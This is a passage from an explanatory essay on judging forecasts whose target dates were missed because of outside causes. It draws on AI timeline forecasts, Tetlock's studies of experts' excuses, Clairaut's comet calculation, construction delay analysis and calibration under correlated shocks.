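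The path can be ambiguous too. For the end of 2026, the original *AI 2027* timelines model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. A path handmade with the newer timelines model, also meant to represent *AI 2027*'s speed, implies about a year. An AI system with a horizon of two months would be well ahead of the first path and behind the second.

### Do the metrics track the event?

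Even a fair average of the metrics is useful only if they track progress toward the event, and SWE-bench Verified may not. OpenAI audited problems in the benchmark that AI systems often failed, and said in February 2026 that more than half of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some of the shortfall against *AI 2027* may therefore have come from flaws in the benchmark.

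The technology writer Ramez Naam raised a broader objection in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026. He compared forecasts based on METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how often AI completes real research tasks. He found that AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's reported figure because he adjusted it for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible and for errors in the AI's tools.

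Estimates of METR's time horizon for current systems were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer must be able to mark them, while real research is messier. He accepts that some gap was expected. METR's task lengths are based on generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to 10 times faster. *AI 2027* had also warned about a gap.

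A constant gap between benchmark and real-world horizons would not change the pace. If benchmark horizons were always 100 times as long as real ones, both would double equally often, and a scorer who compared each with a forecast on its own scale would get the same multiplier from both. The gap would only mean that a given benchmark horizon stood for less ability than people thought. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. He says that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80% success grew dramatically more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicted.

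OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

These figures don't refute Naam, because agents can improve quickly on long tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. OpenAI's agents are close to managing tasks of two to four hours at a 50% success rate, but only 16-minute tasks at Naam's 80% bar. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar and points out that there is no data at 95% or 99%. A higher bar is right for forecasting when a company could do without human programmers, but an agent that fails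 half the time may still save a lot of work for a researcher who can check its output quickly.

The forecasters had already moved away from time horizons. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that using them to predict full coding automation had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. They added methods based on coding uplift and company revenue, and gave the most weight to uplift. Their November update predates Naam's article, so it isn't a reply to it, but its main evidence was METR's estimate of the overall speed of progress at Anthropic, which doesn't depend on how long a task an agent can finish alone.

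Naam also discusses that estimate, citing the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that Anthropic probably sped up in large part because its budget and other resources were growing faster. They did not settle what share was due to AI, whereas METR attributed most of the acceleration to it. If Imas and Garicano are right, the faster pace depends largely on companies continuing to increase their spending, so anyone extrapolating it would also have to forecast company budgets.

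## Judging an outside cause after the fact

A forecaster who set no condition in advance can still argue afterwards that an outside cause delayed the event. The argument may be correct, but by then everyone knows the outcome, and the forecaster wants a better score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about twenty years and asked those who had been wrong to explain themselves.

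### How experts explained their misses

Tetlock's 1998 paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* includes a study of specialists who had made forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. In 1988, some of the specialists on the Soviet Union predicted that the Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. After the Soviet Union instead collapsed in 1991, they tended to reply that the hardliners who attempted a coup that August had almost succeeded. Specialists on South Africa who had expected white minority rule to continue or harden tended to say that it could easily have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Anyone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by 49.4% to 50.6%.

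Tetlock also found that the experts who most wanted simple, settled explanations were the most likely to say that they had almost been right. To measure this preference, he asked them to rate their agreement with eight statements, such as "I dislike questions that can be answered in many different ways", on a nine-point scale, and to write a short answer about whether the 20th century had to be so violent. Two raters, who did not know who had written the answers or what Tetlock was testing, scored each answer from 1, for listing only causes that pushed in one direction, to 7, for fitting conflicting causes into a wider system. The two measures gave similar results, so Tetlock combined them.

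In a 1999 article, Philip Tetlock described five defences that experts used after a failed forecast. Experts who had been more confident in their forecasts used them more. Those who relied heavily on defences tended to stay as confident as before, while those who did not became less confident. A later chapter with the same main title, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), lists whether the defences are rational as a separate question from how often experts use them.

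By the time of his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the list had grown to seven, according to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book. All seven could apply to the late power plant:

| Defence | What a forecaster might say about the plant |
|---|---|
| The test was flawed | "They didn't build the design I was forecasting." |
| Outside shock | "A judge stopped the work." |
| Close call | "They were weeks away from switching it on." |
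| Off on timing | "It will open, just later than I said." |
| Unpredictable world | "Nobody can forecast construction." |
| The right mistake | "It was better to be too hopeful than too gloomy." |
| Bad luck | "I said 80%, and this was the other 20%." |

The book sorts experts along a scale from "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. Hedgehogs relied more on the defences and changed their minds less.

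Tetlock measured this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should change a probability. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives some election result a 20% chance, while a rival theory gives it an 80% chance. If the result happens, the expert's confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 19% of the amount Bayes' theorem required, and foxes by 59%. In this example, a hedgehog would end at 74% and a fox at 62%. Jason Collins's notes on *Expert Political Judgment* also give the 19% and 59% figures, and add that some hedgehogs became more confident after a miss.

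After a correct forecast, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance prescribed by Bayes' theorem, and foxes moved 60%. If the expert in the example has one miss and then one equally informative success, the theorem returns their confidence to its original 80%. A hedgehog who moved by the average amounts would end at 88%, more confident than at the start despite being right only half the time, and a fox would end at 77%.

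Tetlock warned against treating every defence as bias, because any of them can be correct in a particular case. An outside shock can be a good reason not to change one's mind. If a judge was equally likely to stop the plant under either theory of the building work, a delay caused by the judge is no evidence against either theory. An expert who moved only 19% of the way may have been justified. But outside causes can also make a bad forecast come true, so experts should learn less from their successes too, whereas hedgehogs moved most of the way after a success.

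### "It will still happen"

Unlike the outside-shock defence, the off-on-timing defence does not require a cause, because the forecaster claims only that the event is still coming. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) treats the off-on-timing defence as one of the classic ways to protect a belief, along with the claim that the event almost happened.

In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of his 2005 book, Tetlock described how supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq responded when troops did not find the predicted weapons of mass destruction. Some asked for patience, saying the weapons would turn up. Others said that loyalists of the old government had smuggled them into Syria, or that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make. The American search later ended without finding stockpiles, but those who asked for patience had set no deadline, so nobody could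 refute them at the time.

Even if the event eventually happens, that may be weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. If something has a 5% chance of happening each year, it has about a 10% chance of happening within two years and a 64% chance within twenty. So someone who forecasts it "within two years" for no good reason will, given enough time, be able to say "I was only wrong about the timing" more often than not.

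Blaming an outside cause is a better defence when the date was incidental to the forecast. An engineer who warns that corrosion will bring down a bridge within five years has told its owners something useful even if the bridge falls in year seven. But the owners of a power plant already expect it to open eventually, so the date was most of what A's forecast offered them, and A needs to explain why the date was wrong.

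### Partial credit for being almost right

Tetlock also tested whether his ranking of forecasters would change if he gave the experts some credit for their defences. When an expert claimed to have been nearly right, Tetlock narrowed the gap between the forecast and the outcome. For example, halving the gap for A's 80% forecast for "by the end of year 3" would treat the outcome as 0.40 instead of 0, which would lower A's Brier score from 0.64 to (0.80 − 0.40)² = 0.16.

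According to LeCompte, this credit narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large adjustments closed it. Adjusting for the difficulty of the questions helped both groups, so hedgehogs did not catch up. Adjusting for disputes about what had happened did not change the ranking either, because both groups raised such disputes about equally often. When the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner replied in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011) that the book or a later symposium had already considered each of his arguments.

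This is good evidence that excuses did not explain the hedgehogs' poor record as a whole. But adjusting for excuses would be a bad way to score forecasts routinely, because experts get the credit just by claiming it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 events happen, and that a bold forecaster gave each one 90% while a cautious forecaster gave each one 70%. Their average Brier scores are 0.33 and 0.25, where lower is better. Now suppose the bold forecaster excuses half of the 40 misses and the cautious one a quarter, and each excuse halves the gap between forecast and outcome. The averages become 0.209 and 0.213, which puts the bold forecaster slightly ahead. If both excuse every miss, the bold forecaster scores 0.087 and the cautious one 0.103, even though nobody has checked whether any of the excuses is true.

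To check one, somebody has to work out how much later the event happened because of the outside cause.

### How Clairaut calculated a comet's delay

Edmond Halley noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths. He concluded that they were a single comet and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. The intervals between its past returns had varied, and he suspected that Jupiter's pull was the cause. The comet's closest approaches to the Sun in 1607 and 1682 were just under 75 years apart. If the next interval had been the same length, the comet would have made its next closest approach in August 1757.

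The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut, helped by Jérôme Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute, calculated how long the planets would delay the return of Halley's comet. In November 1758 he announced that the comet would take 618 days longer than its previous interval, 518 because of Jupiter and 100 because of Saturn. He predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, with a possible error of about a month. Johann Palitzsch, an amateur astronomer in Saxony, spotted the comet on 25 December 1758. It passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759, about 586 days later than the previous interval implied. Clairaut was therefore wrong by about a month, or 5% of the delay.

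Clairaut's explanation was convincing because he could not have fitted it to the result. He calculated the delay from the law of gravity and the positions of the planets, and published it before anyone had seen the comet. If someone had first claimed in March 1759 that the planets had delayed the comet by exactly 586 days, the claim would have matched the date perfectly but been much weaker evidence that the planets were the cause.

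Once an astronomer had calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on a comet, that pull was part of his model and could no longer excuse the comet's lateness. Likewise, a forecaster who starts to include court orders in forecasts can no longer use them to excuse a missed date.

### "But for" analysis

People in the construction industry often have to estimate the length of a delay because many contracts make a builder pay for each day a project is late, unless the client was responsible. One way to settle disputes over these delays is "but for" analysis. The analyst reconstructs the order in which the work was actually done and which tasks had to wait for others, then removes the disputed delay and recalculates when the project would have finished. The Society of Construction Law's *Delay and Disruption Protocol* calls this "collapsed as-built" analysis and lists it as one of six methods.

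A stoppage can delay the opening by less time than the stoppage lasts. Suppose the court order lasts 12 months and moves the end of the building work from month 36 to month 48, but another company doesn't finish the power line to the grid until month 42. The plant can't deliver electricity until both are finished. It opens in month 48, but without the order it would have opened in month 42, so the order delayed it by only six months. The other six months of A's miss came from the power line.

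The delay can also be longer than the order that caused it. If the crews take jobs elsewhere during the stoppage and need three months to reassemble, a 12-month order delays the project by 15 months.

These calculations depend on what the analyst assumes people would have done. The company building the power line may have worked more slowly because it knew the court had stopped the plant. In that case, removing the order from the schedule while leaving the line at month 42 understates the delay the order caused.

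Delays are harder to attribute when their causes overlap. Suppose the builders discover a faulty turbine on the day of the court order and need 12 months to replace it, which they can do while the order is in force. The plant would still have opened in month 48 if only one of the two problems had occurred. Taking out one cause at a time therefore suggests that neither delayed the plant, but it would have opened in month 36 without either problem.

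Under English construction law, if a delay caused by the client overlaps with one that is the builder's own fault, the builder generally gets extra time but no extra money. A scorer can make a similar compromise by cutting off A's forecast at the date of the order. That removes the penalty for lateness without giving A credit for an opening in year 3 that the faulty turbine would have prevented anyway.

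### Rescoring the plant

In the original example, only the court order held up the plant, so "but for" analysis subtracts exactly one year and puts the opening in year 3. The ranked probability scores change from 0.75 for A and 0.74 for B, nearly a tie, to 0.15 for A and 1.54 for B, an easy win for A. Unlike the cut-off scores, the new scores reflect the fact that the builders needed only one more year once they were allowed to work.

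The shifted score measures how well A and B understood the building work. The scorer should publish it alongside the raw score, because the factory owner needed electricity in the year it actually arrived. The shifted score is also slightly unfair to anyone who allowed for lawsuits. It ranks the more careful version of A's table, which allowed for them, just behind the original.

With a real plant, an analyst could only say how likely it was that the plant would have opened in year 3 without the order. Let that probability be q, and suppose that otherwise it would have opened in year 4 anyway. Each forecaster's score is then an average of the scores for the two years:

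A: 0.15q + 0.75(1 − q)

B: 1.54q + 0.74(1 − q)

On the first measure, A does better if q is more than about 1%, because the raw scores were so close. On the single question "by the end of year 3?", the averages are 0.04q + 0.64(1 − q) for A and 0.81q + 0.01(1 − q) for B, so A does better only if q is more than 45%. An analyst who thinks there is a 30% chance that the plant would have opened in year 3 would put A ahead on the first measure and B ahead on the second.

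Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) tested how alternative histories would change the results of real forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons, or that borders would change, over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war before 2022. A scorer who can choose the alternative history can therefore change whether specialists appear to forecast better than generalists.

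### When to accept the excuse

People should be able to check the cause independently of the delay, as with a condition stated in advance. This rules out explanations like "bad luck" and "nobody can forecast construction". The cause must also have started before the missed date, so a court order in year 5 can't explain why a plant was not open in year 3. The original forecast needs to be on record too, since LeCompte reports that experts remembered their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been.

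Someone other than the forecaster should estimate the length of the delay, preferably before the event happens. If the plant had opened in year 5 after the same one-year order, taking out one year would give A a ranked score of 0.75. If A could persuade the scorer that the order had delayed the plant by two years, because the crews had scattered, the score would improve to 0.15. A might be right about the crews, but has too much to gain from a longer estimate to be the one who makes it.

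The cause should also lie outside the process that the forecaster claimed to understand. The shattered blade at Vineyard Wind does not excuse someone who forecast how long it would take to build a wind farm, but the government's order to stop work might. Similarly, De Klerk and Mandela changed the course of events, but the specialists on South African politics can hardly call two of the country's leading politicians an outside disturbance. An excuse is also weaker if publishing the forecast helped cause the delay, as when opponents sue because they have read the opening date.

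Finally, the event should happen on the forecast date plus the estimated delay, and the excuse is unconfirmed until it does. At the end of year 2, A's table had 70% left for later dates, including 50% for year 3, so A gave the plant a 71% chance of opening after one more year of work. B's table had 95% left, including 5% for year 3, so B gave it a 5% chance. The plant did open after one more year of work, which A had considered about 14 times as likely as B had. If it had taken three more years of work, the court order would have explained only part of the delay, and A would have had to admit that the builders were slow.

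Applied to the cases above, these requirements give quite different results:

| Excuse | Cause on record? | Delay estimated by someone else? | Outside the forecaster's subject? | Event arrived on the shifted schedule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court stopped the plant | Yes | Yes, one year | Yes | Yes |
| Planets delayed the comet | Yes | Yes, before anyone saw it | Yes, if the forecast only repeated the last orbit | Yes, to within about a month |
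| The Soviet coup almost succeeded | Yes | No | No | No |
| Iraq's weapons will turn up | No | No | Unclear | No |

The Soviet coup is the hardest case. It happened, and a historian may reasonably believe that it nearly succeeded, but Soviet politics had no construction schedule from which to work out what would have happened next. The Quebec referendum is better evidence of a close call because the vote count measured how close it was. It still doesn't reveal an outside cause. The specialists who expected Quebec to leave don't need their scores adjusted, because the Brier score already penalizes a 55% forecast of secession far less than a 95% one.

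### Forecasts that come true by luck

The court order that hurt A also gave B a nearly perfect Brier score on "by the end of year 3?". B expected the building work to be slow, but it wasn't, so B was right for the wrong reason. A scorer who excuses A also has to take this credit away from B.

If A wants the scorer to ignore the court order at the first plant, the scorer must also ignore outside events that help A. Suppose A and B gave the same probabilities for a second plant, where the builders are a year behind. They make up the year by buying finished turbines from a project that collapsed elsewhere. The plant opens in year 3, so A easily gets the better ranked score. Without the turbines, it would have opened in year 4, and A and B would have been almost tied.

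Correcting only the misses can make an overconfident forecaster look well calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 plants an 80% chance of opening on time. Without outside events, 70 would open on time. Outside trouble delays 10 of those 70, and outside help rescues 10 of the other 30, so 70 still open on time. A scorer who excuses the 10 delays but ignores the 10 rescues counts 80 plants as on time, and the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated. Correcting for the rescues as well brings the count back to 70.

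People are bad at applying this rule to themselves. In another study in his 1998 paper, Tetlock asked experts whether past events could have turned out differently, such as whether Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if it had kept bombing British airfields and radar stations. One theory of international relations holds that when a state becomes too powerful, others join forces against it, which implies that Hitler was bound to fail. Experts who believed this theory were more sceptical of such suggestions than those who didn't. They most often replied that the change would not have mattered much in the long run. Experts with a strong preference for simple, settled explanations were again the most defensive, this time by denying that history had been a close call.

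This scepticism could be justified if the theory is true. But LeCompte also reports that hedgehogs did not accept from their rivals the near-miss defences they used themselves. They tended to see the distant past as inevitable and the recent past, in which their own forecasts had failed, as full of accidents.

The scorer therefore can't rely on forecasters to report their own good luck. One solution is for someone who has not seen the forecasts to look for outside causes at every plant, including those that opened on time. Another is to let rivals examine each other's successes, since B has an incentive to find out about A's cheap turbines. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues propose a related scheme in which opposing schools of thought negotiate bets in advance and earn credit on scorecards for honouring the results.

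Either method takes a lot of work, and luck that helped a project is harder to find than luck that hurt it. A court order leaves a public record, but a lawsuit that an opponent decided not to file may not. A scorer who can't examine the successes as carefully as the misses should use the raw scores for both.

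## Calibration when one delay moves many forecasts

A forecaster who habitually names dates too early can blame each miss on a different outside cause. Checking calibration over many forecasts can expose the habit. But a long record may still contain little evidence if a single strike or war delayed most of the events in it.

### Checking dates against the forecast

The simplest check is to count how many events happened before the dates the forecaster gave. About 10% should happen before the forecaster's 10% dates, about half before the median dates, and about 90% before the 90% dates.

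A finer check records the probability the forecaster gave each event of happening by the date on which it happened. Lerch and colleagues call a forecaster "probabilistically calibrated" if these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a histogram, the bars should be about the same height. Tall bars on the right mean that events kept happening later than the forecaster expected. Tall bars at both ends mean that the forecaster's ranges were too narrow.

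A had given the power plant an 80% chance of opening by the end of year 3 and a 90% chance by the end of year 4, so the year 4 opening falls between 0.80 and 0.90 on A's cumulative distribution. On B's, it falls between 0.10 and 0.15. Neither value is alarming, since a calibrated forecaster gets a value above 0.80 one time in five.

With thousands of forecasts the pattern is much clearer. In the experiment by Taggart and colleagues with imaginary products, Hannah, Penny and Omar differ only in how long they expect the last stage before a failure to take. Hannah is right, Penny expects half the true average and Omar expects three times as much. The following percentages can be worked out from those assumptions:

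| Where failures fall in the forecast | Hannah | Penny (too early) | Omar (too late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth (0 to 0.2) | 20% | 11% | 49% |
| Second fifth | 20% | 12% | 30% |
| Third fifth | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Fourth fifth | 20% | 19% | 6% |
| Last fifth (0.8 to 1) | 20% | 45% | 1% |
| Before the median date | 50% | 29% | 88% |

A good overall result can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose 30% of wind farms and 70% of solar farms open before a forecaster's median dates. If there are equal numbers of each, half of all the farms open before those dates, even though the forecaster's dates are too early for wind and too late for solar. The scorer can catch this by checking each type separately.

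### Counting only the events that happened

Leaving out events that haven't happened yet biases a calibration check. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability for each of 100 events evenly over the next ten years, and is right to do so. After five years, about 50 have happened, all in the first half of the forecast period. A scorer who looks only at those would conclude that the forecaster expects events too late. But the forecaster gave each event a 50% chance of happening by the end of year 5, and about half of the 100 did, so the forecasts are calibrated.

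This is a version of what Lerch and colleagues call the forecaster's dilemma. If people examine forecasts only after a striking event, forecasters benefit from always predicting such events. Suppose companies announce 100 breakthroughs and 10 arrive by their deadlines. An honest forecaster gives each a 10% chance, and an enthusiast gives each 95%. On those 10, the enthusiast's average Brier score is 0.0025 and the honest forecaster's is 0.81. Over all 100, the enthusiast scores 0.81 and the honest forecaster 0.09.

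Lerch and colleagues showed the same reversal with 10,000 simulated outcomes. A "perfect" forecaster knew the average around which each outcome would vary, and an "extremist" knew it too but always added 2.5. Across all outcomes, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the smaller average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35. The reversal disappeared when the outcomes were predictable enough, because the perfect forecaster could then predict the extremes.

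Forecasters can face serious consequences. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the failure to warn the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

The remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster said, never by what happened. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives the example of supermarket sales. A forecast of average sales is always above zero, so every item that sells no units on a given day was "over-forecast", however good the forecasts are. Similarly, if a critic picks the ten most delayed power plants in a country, nearly all the forecasts for them will have been too early, even if the forecaster was calibrated. A fair critic would take every plant that the forecaster gave an 80% chance of opening by a certain date,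 and count how many opened by then.

### Why surprises usually make things late

Outside causes delay projects more often than they speed them up. One reason is that a project can't finish until every necessary part is ready. Suppose a plant needs turbines and a power line, and each is equally likely to be six months early, on time or six months late, independently of the other. The plant has a one in nine chance of opening early, since both parts must be early, and a five in nine chance of opening late, since either part can delay it. On average it opens 2.7 months late, although neither part is late on average.

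Projects can also run late by more than they can finish early. A three-year project can't finish more than three years early, but a lawsuit could delay it by ten.

People tend to leave such delays out of their forecasts. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. On average the students expected to take 34 days and took 56, and only 30% finished by the date they had given. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as possible, they allowed an average of only 49 days, and about half took longer than their own worst-case estimate. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later, so the true delay was greater. Many students finished within 5 or 10 days of their best estimate and some finished far later,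 but almost nobody finished much earlier.

In another of their studies, students were on average 84% sure that they would finish a school project by the date they predicted, but 44% did. The researchers asked them to think aloud while they made the predictions. Roughly 71% of the students' thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% about what might go wrong and 1% about past problems.

When the students explained why earlier projects had run late, they tended to blame outside causes that were temporary and specific to that occasion. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames unfinished weekend work on a visit from the in-laws, and expects to finish it next weekend when they are away. The excuse may be true, but if the academic treats every interruption as a one-off, the next forecast will include no interruptions, even though something interrupts most weekends. In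 a further study, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experiences with their predictions.

According to *Backward planning*, later research has found that people underestimate completion times for a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks. The students' forecasts were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did. The forecasts mostly needed later dates and a longer tail.

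In reference-class forecasting, planners collect a sample of similar projects, find out how their results were distributed, and compare the new project with them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed this method in 2003, according to *Planning for the planning fallacy*. The essay *Planning Fallacy* advises planners to ignore whatever seems special about their own project.

Suppose 20 earlier plants were each planned to take three years to build. Two took two years, eight took three, five took four, three took five, one took eight and one never opened. A forecaster who uses these figures gives a 10% chance of opening by the end of year 2, 50% by year 3 and 90% by year 5. The 90% date is two years after the median, while the 10% date is one year before it. If the forecaster made the range symmetrical by putting the 90% date in year 4, a quarter of plants would miss that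 date instead of a tenth.

The reference class includes strikes and lawsuits that nobody would have thought to list, but it can still leave out rare shocks. If all 20 plants were built during a peaceful decade, the figures include no delays caused by war, and a war would delay every plant under construction at once.

### One shock, many misses

Suppose 90% of dated forecasts come true in normal years and 40% in shock years, and one year in five has a shock. The overall share that come true is:

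0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80

A forecaster who can't tell in advance which years will have shocks, and always says 80%, is calibrated over many years. But in a normal year about 90 of 100 forecasts come true, and the forecaster looks underconfident. In a shock year about 40 come true, and the forecaster looks badly overconfident. If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would nearly always get between 72 and 88 right, but this forecaster usually falls outside that range in both kinds of year.

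Waiting a few years may not help. If the chance of a shock is 20% each year, there is a 33% chance that five years will pass without one (0.8⁵). In that case, a forecaster who has never considered shocks and always says 90% will look perfectly calibrated, and one who says 80% will look underconfident.

### How many tests a track record contains

The number of independent tests in a year's forecasts depends on how strongly their outcomes are correlated. The variance of a single outcome (1 if the forecast comes true, 0 if not) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The part of it that comes from the kind of year is:

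0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.8)² = 0.008 + 0.032 = 0.04

If nothing else links the outcomes, the correlation ρ between any two forecasts for the same year is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. For m forecasts in that year:

effective number of tests = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Twenty forecasts therefore carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and 100 carry about as much as 3.9. The total for one year stays below 4 no matter how many forecasts are made, because extra forecasts don't reveal how often shocks occur.

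Twenty forecasts a year for ten years provide about as much evidence as 35 independent forecasts. The margin of error on the share that come true is therefore about 13 percentage points either way, instead of the 6 expected from 200 independent forecasts. Spreading forecasts over time makes it easier to demonstrate calibration, since 100 forecasts made in one year are equivalent to only 3.9 independent ones, while 10 a year for ten years are equivalent to 31. If shocks last for several years, forecasts for neighbouring years are also correlated, and these equivalent numbers are lower.

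A scorer could keep only one forecast from each year, which would make the tests independent but leave just 10 of them. It is better for the forecaster to give three separate probabilities: a 20% chance of a shock, a 90% chance of success without one and a 40% chance with one. The scorer can then check the 90% against every forecast from the years without a shock, because those outcomes don't share one, but can still check the 20% only once a year.

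The scorer can't split the forecast into shock and no-shock cases afterwards, because they can't tell from a plain 80% what the forecaster thought about shocks. It could mean, for example, a 10% chance of a shock, with a 40% chance of success if the shock happens and an 84% chance if it doesn't.

### Forecasts of AI in 2025

Forecasts about AI often have this problem, because a single new model can change many results at once. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. The AI Digest ran the survey and recruited respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter. Some professional or academic experience in AI was reported by 73% of them, mostly five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

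The survey asked about five benchmarks, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Some respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the answer.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
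| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| AI company revenue | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Public concern | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

(Epoch AI later raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3%, so the 86% may be based on the old figure.)

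About 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that calibration requires. If the ranges were independent, the margin of error would be less than 3 percentage points. But all the ranges for a question were scored against the same outcome, and there were only seven questions. Treating each question as one test gives a margin of about 10 points.

Even seven is too high a count of independent results. Epoch AI notes that results on OSWorld and FrontierMath are quite correlated with those on the other three benchmarks, perhaps because all five reflect the same general ability. OpenAI's o3 alone had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to about 72%. Before o3's release, the median FrontierMath forecast was well below the eventual result, and afterwards it was somewhat above it. This shared surprise made progress look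 faster, so shared surprises don't always make events late.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, which is some evidence that the respondents were too cautious. The forecasts imply only a 12% chance of all three rising if the increases were independent, but more capable models could raise all three together, which makes the evidence weaker. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.

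According to the review, forecasters as a whole should not change their views much because of the SWE-bench miss, which might have been chance, but the revenue miss is more significant. Many respondents had extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8 times. They had also started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion.

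The survey could not show whether people who expected human-level machines soon were better or worse forecasters. Those who expected them by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Even a clear difference would not have shown who was right about the arrival date. As Epoch AI points out, someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level machines to take decades, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

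## How a date should be revised as time passes

Forecasters usually revise a date several times before the event happens. The power plant had not opened by the end of year 2, so A and B could rule out the first two years and scale up their probabilities for later years. The court order then delayed every possible opening date by one year.

| | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 or later, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
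| A, original forecast | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A, end of year 2, before the order | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| A, after the order | 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| B, end of year 2, before the order | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| B, after the order | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A's most likely opening year has moved from year 3 to year 4, but A's view of the plant has not changed. Both before and after the court order, A gave the plant a 71% chance of needing one more year of work. A can make this clear by stating with the new date that the added year is due entirely to the court order, not to the building work.

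The revised rows assume that the stoppage will last exactly a year. If A thought there was a 30% chance that the court would extend it by another year, the probability for year 4 would be 0.71 × 0.7 = 0.50.

### Why an honest date drifts later

If you expect to raise your forecast next month, you already have a reason to raise it today. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities you might hold next month, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one.

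A's original forecast passes this test. A gave an 80% chance of opening by the end of year 3. After one year there is a 10% chance that the plant has opened, which would raise that forecast to 100%, and a 90% chance that it has not, which would lower it to 0.70/0.90 = 78%. The average is:

0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.78 = 0.80

A can therefore predict that the forecast will probably fall a little in the first year. The rule only requires the expected change to be zero, so an unlikely large rise must balance the likely small fall.

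The same thing happens to dates. If the last column means year 5, A's average opening date is 2.9 years after the start. If the plant hasn't opened after one year, the average becomes 3.1, and after two years it becomes 3.4, without any bad news about the building work. In the extreme case, where an event has the same chance of happening every year, the expected wait never gets shorter, so an honest forecaster makes the date a year later every year. So a date that keeps slipping before the event has happened doesn't prove bias.

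Revisions can also show whether a forecaster had allowed for outside delays. Suppose that at the end of year 2, A's 71% for year 3 had included a 20% chance of a court order that would rule out that year. If the judge had then dismissed the case, A should have raised the forecast to 0.71/0.8 = 89%. A forecaster who stays at 71% after such a dismissal probably hadn't allowed for the court order.

### Too much movement or too little

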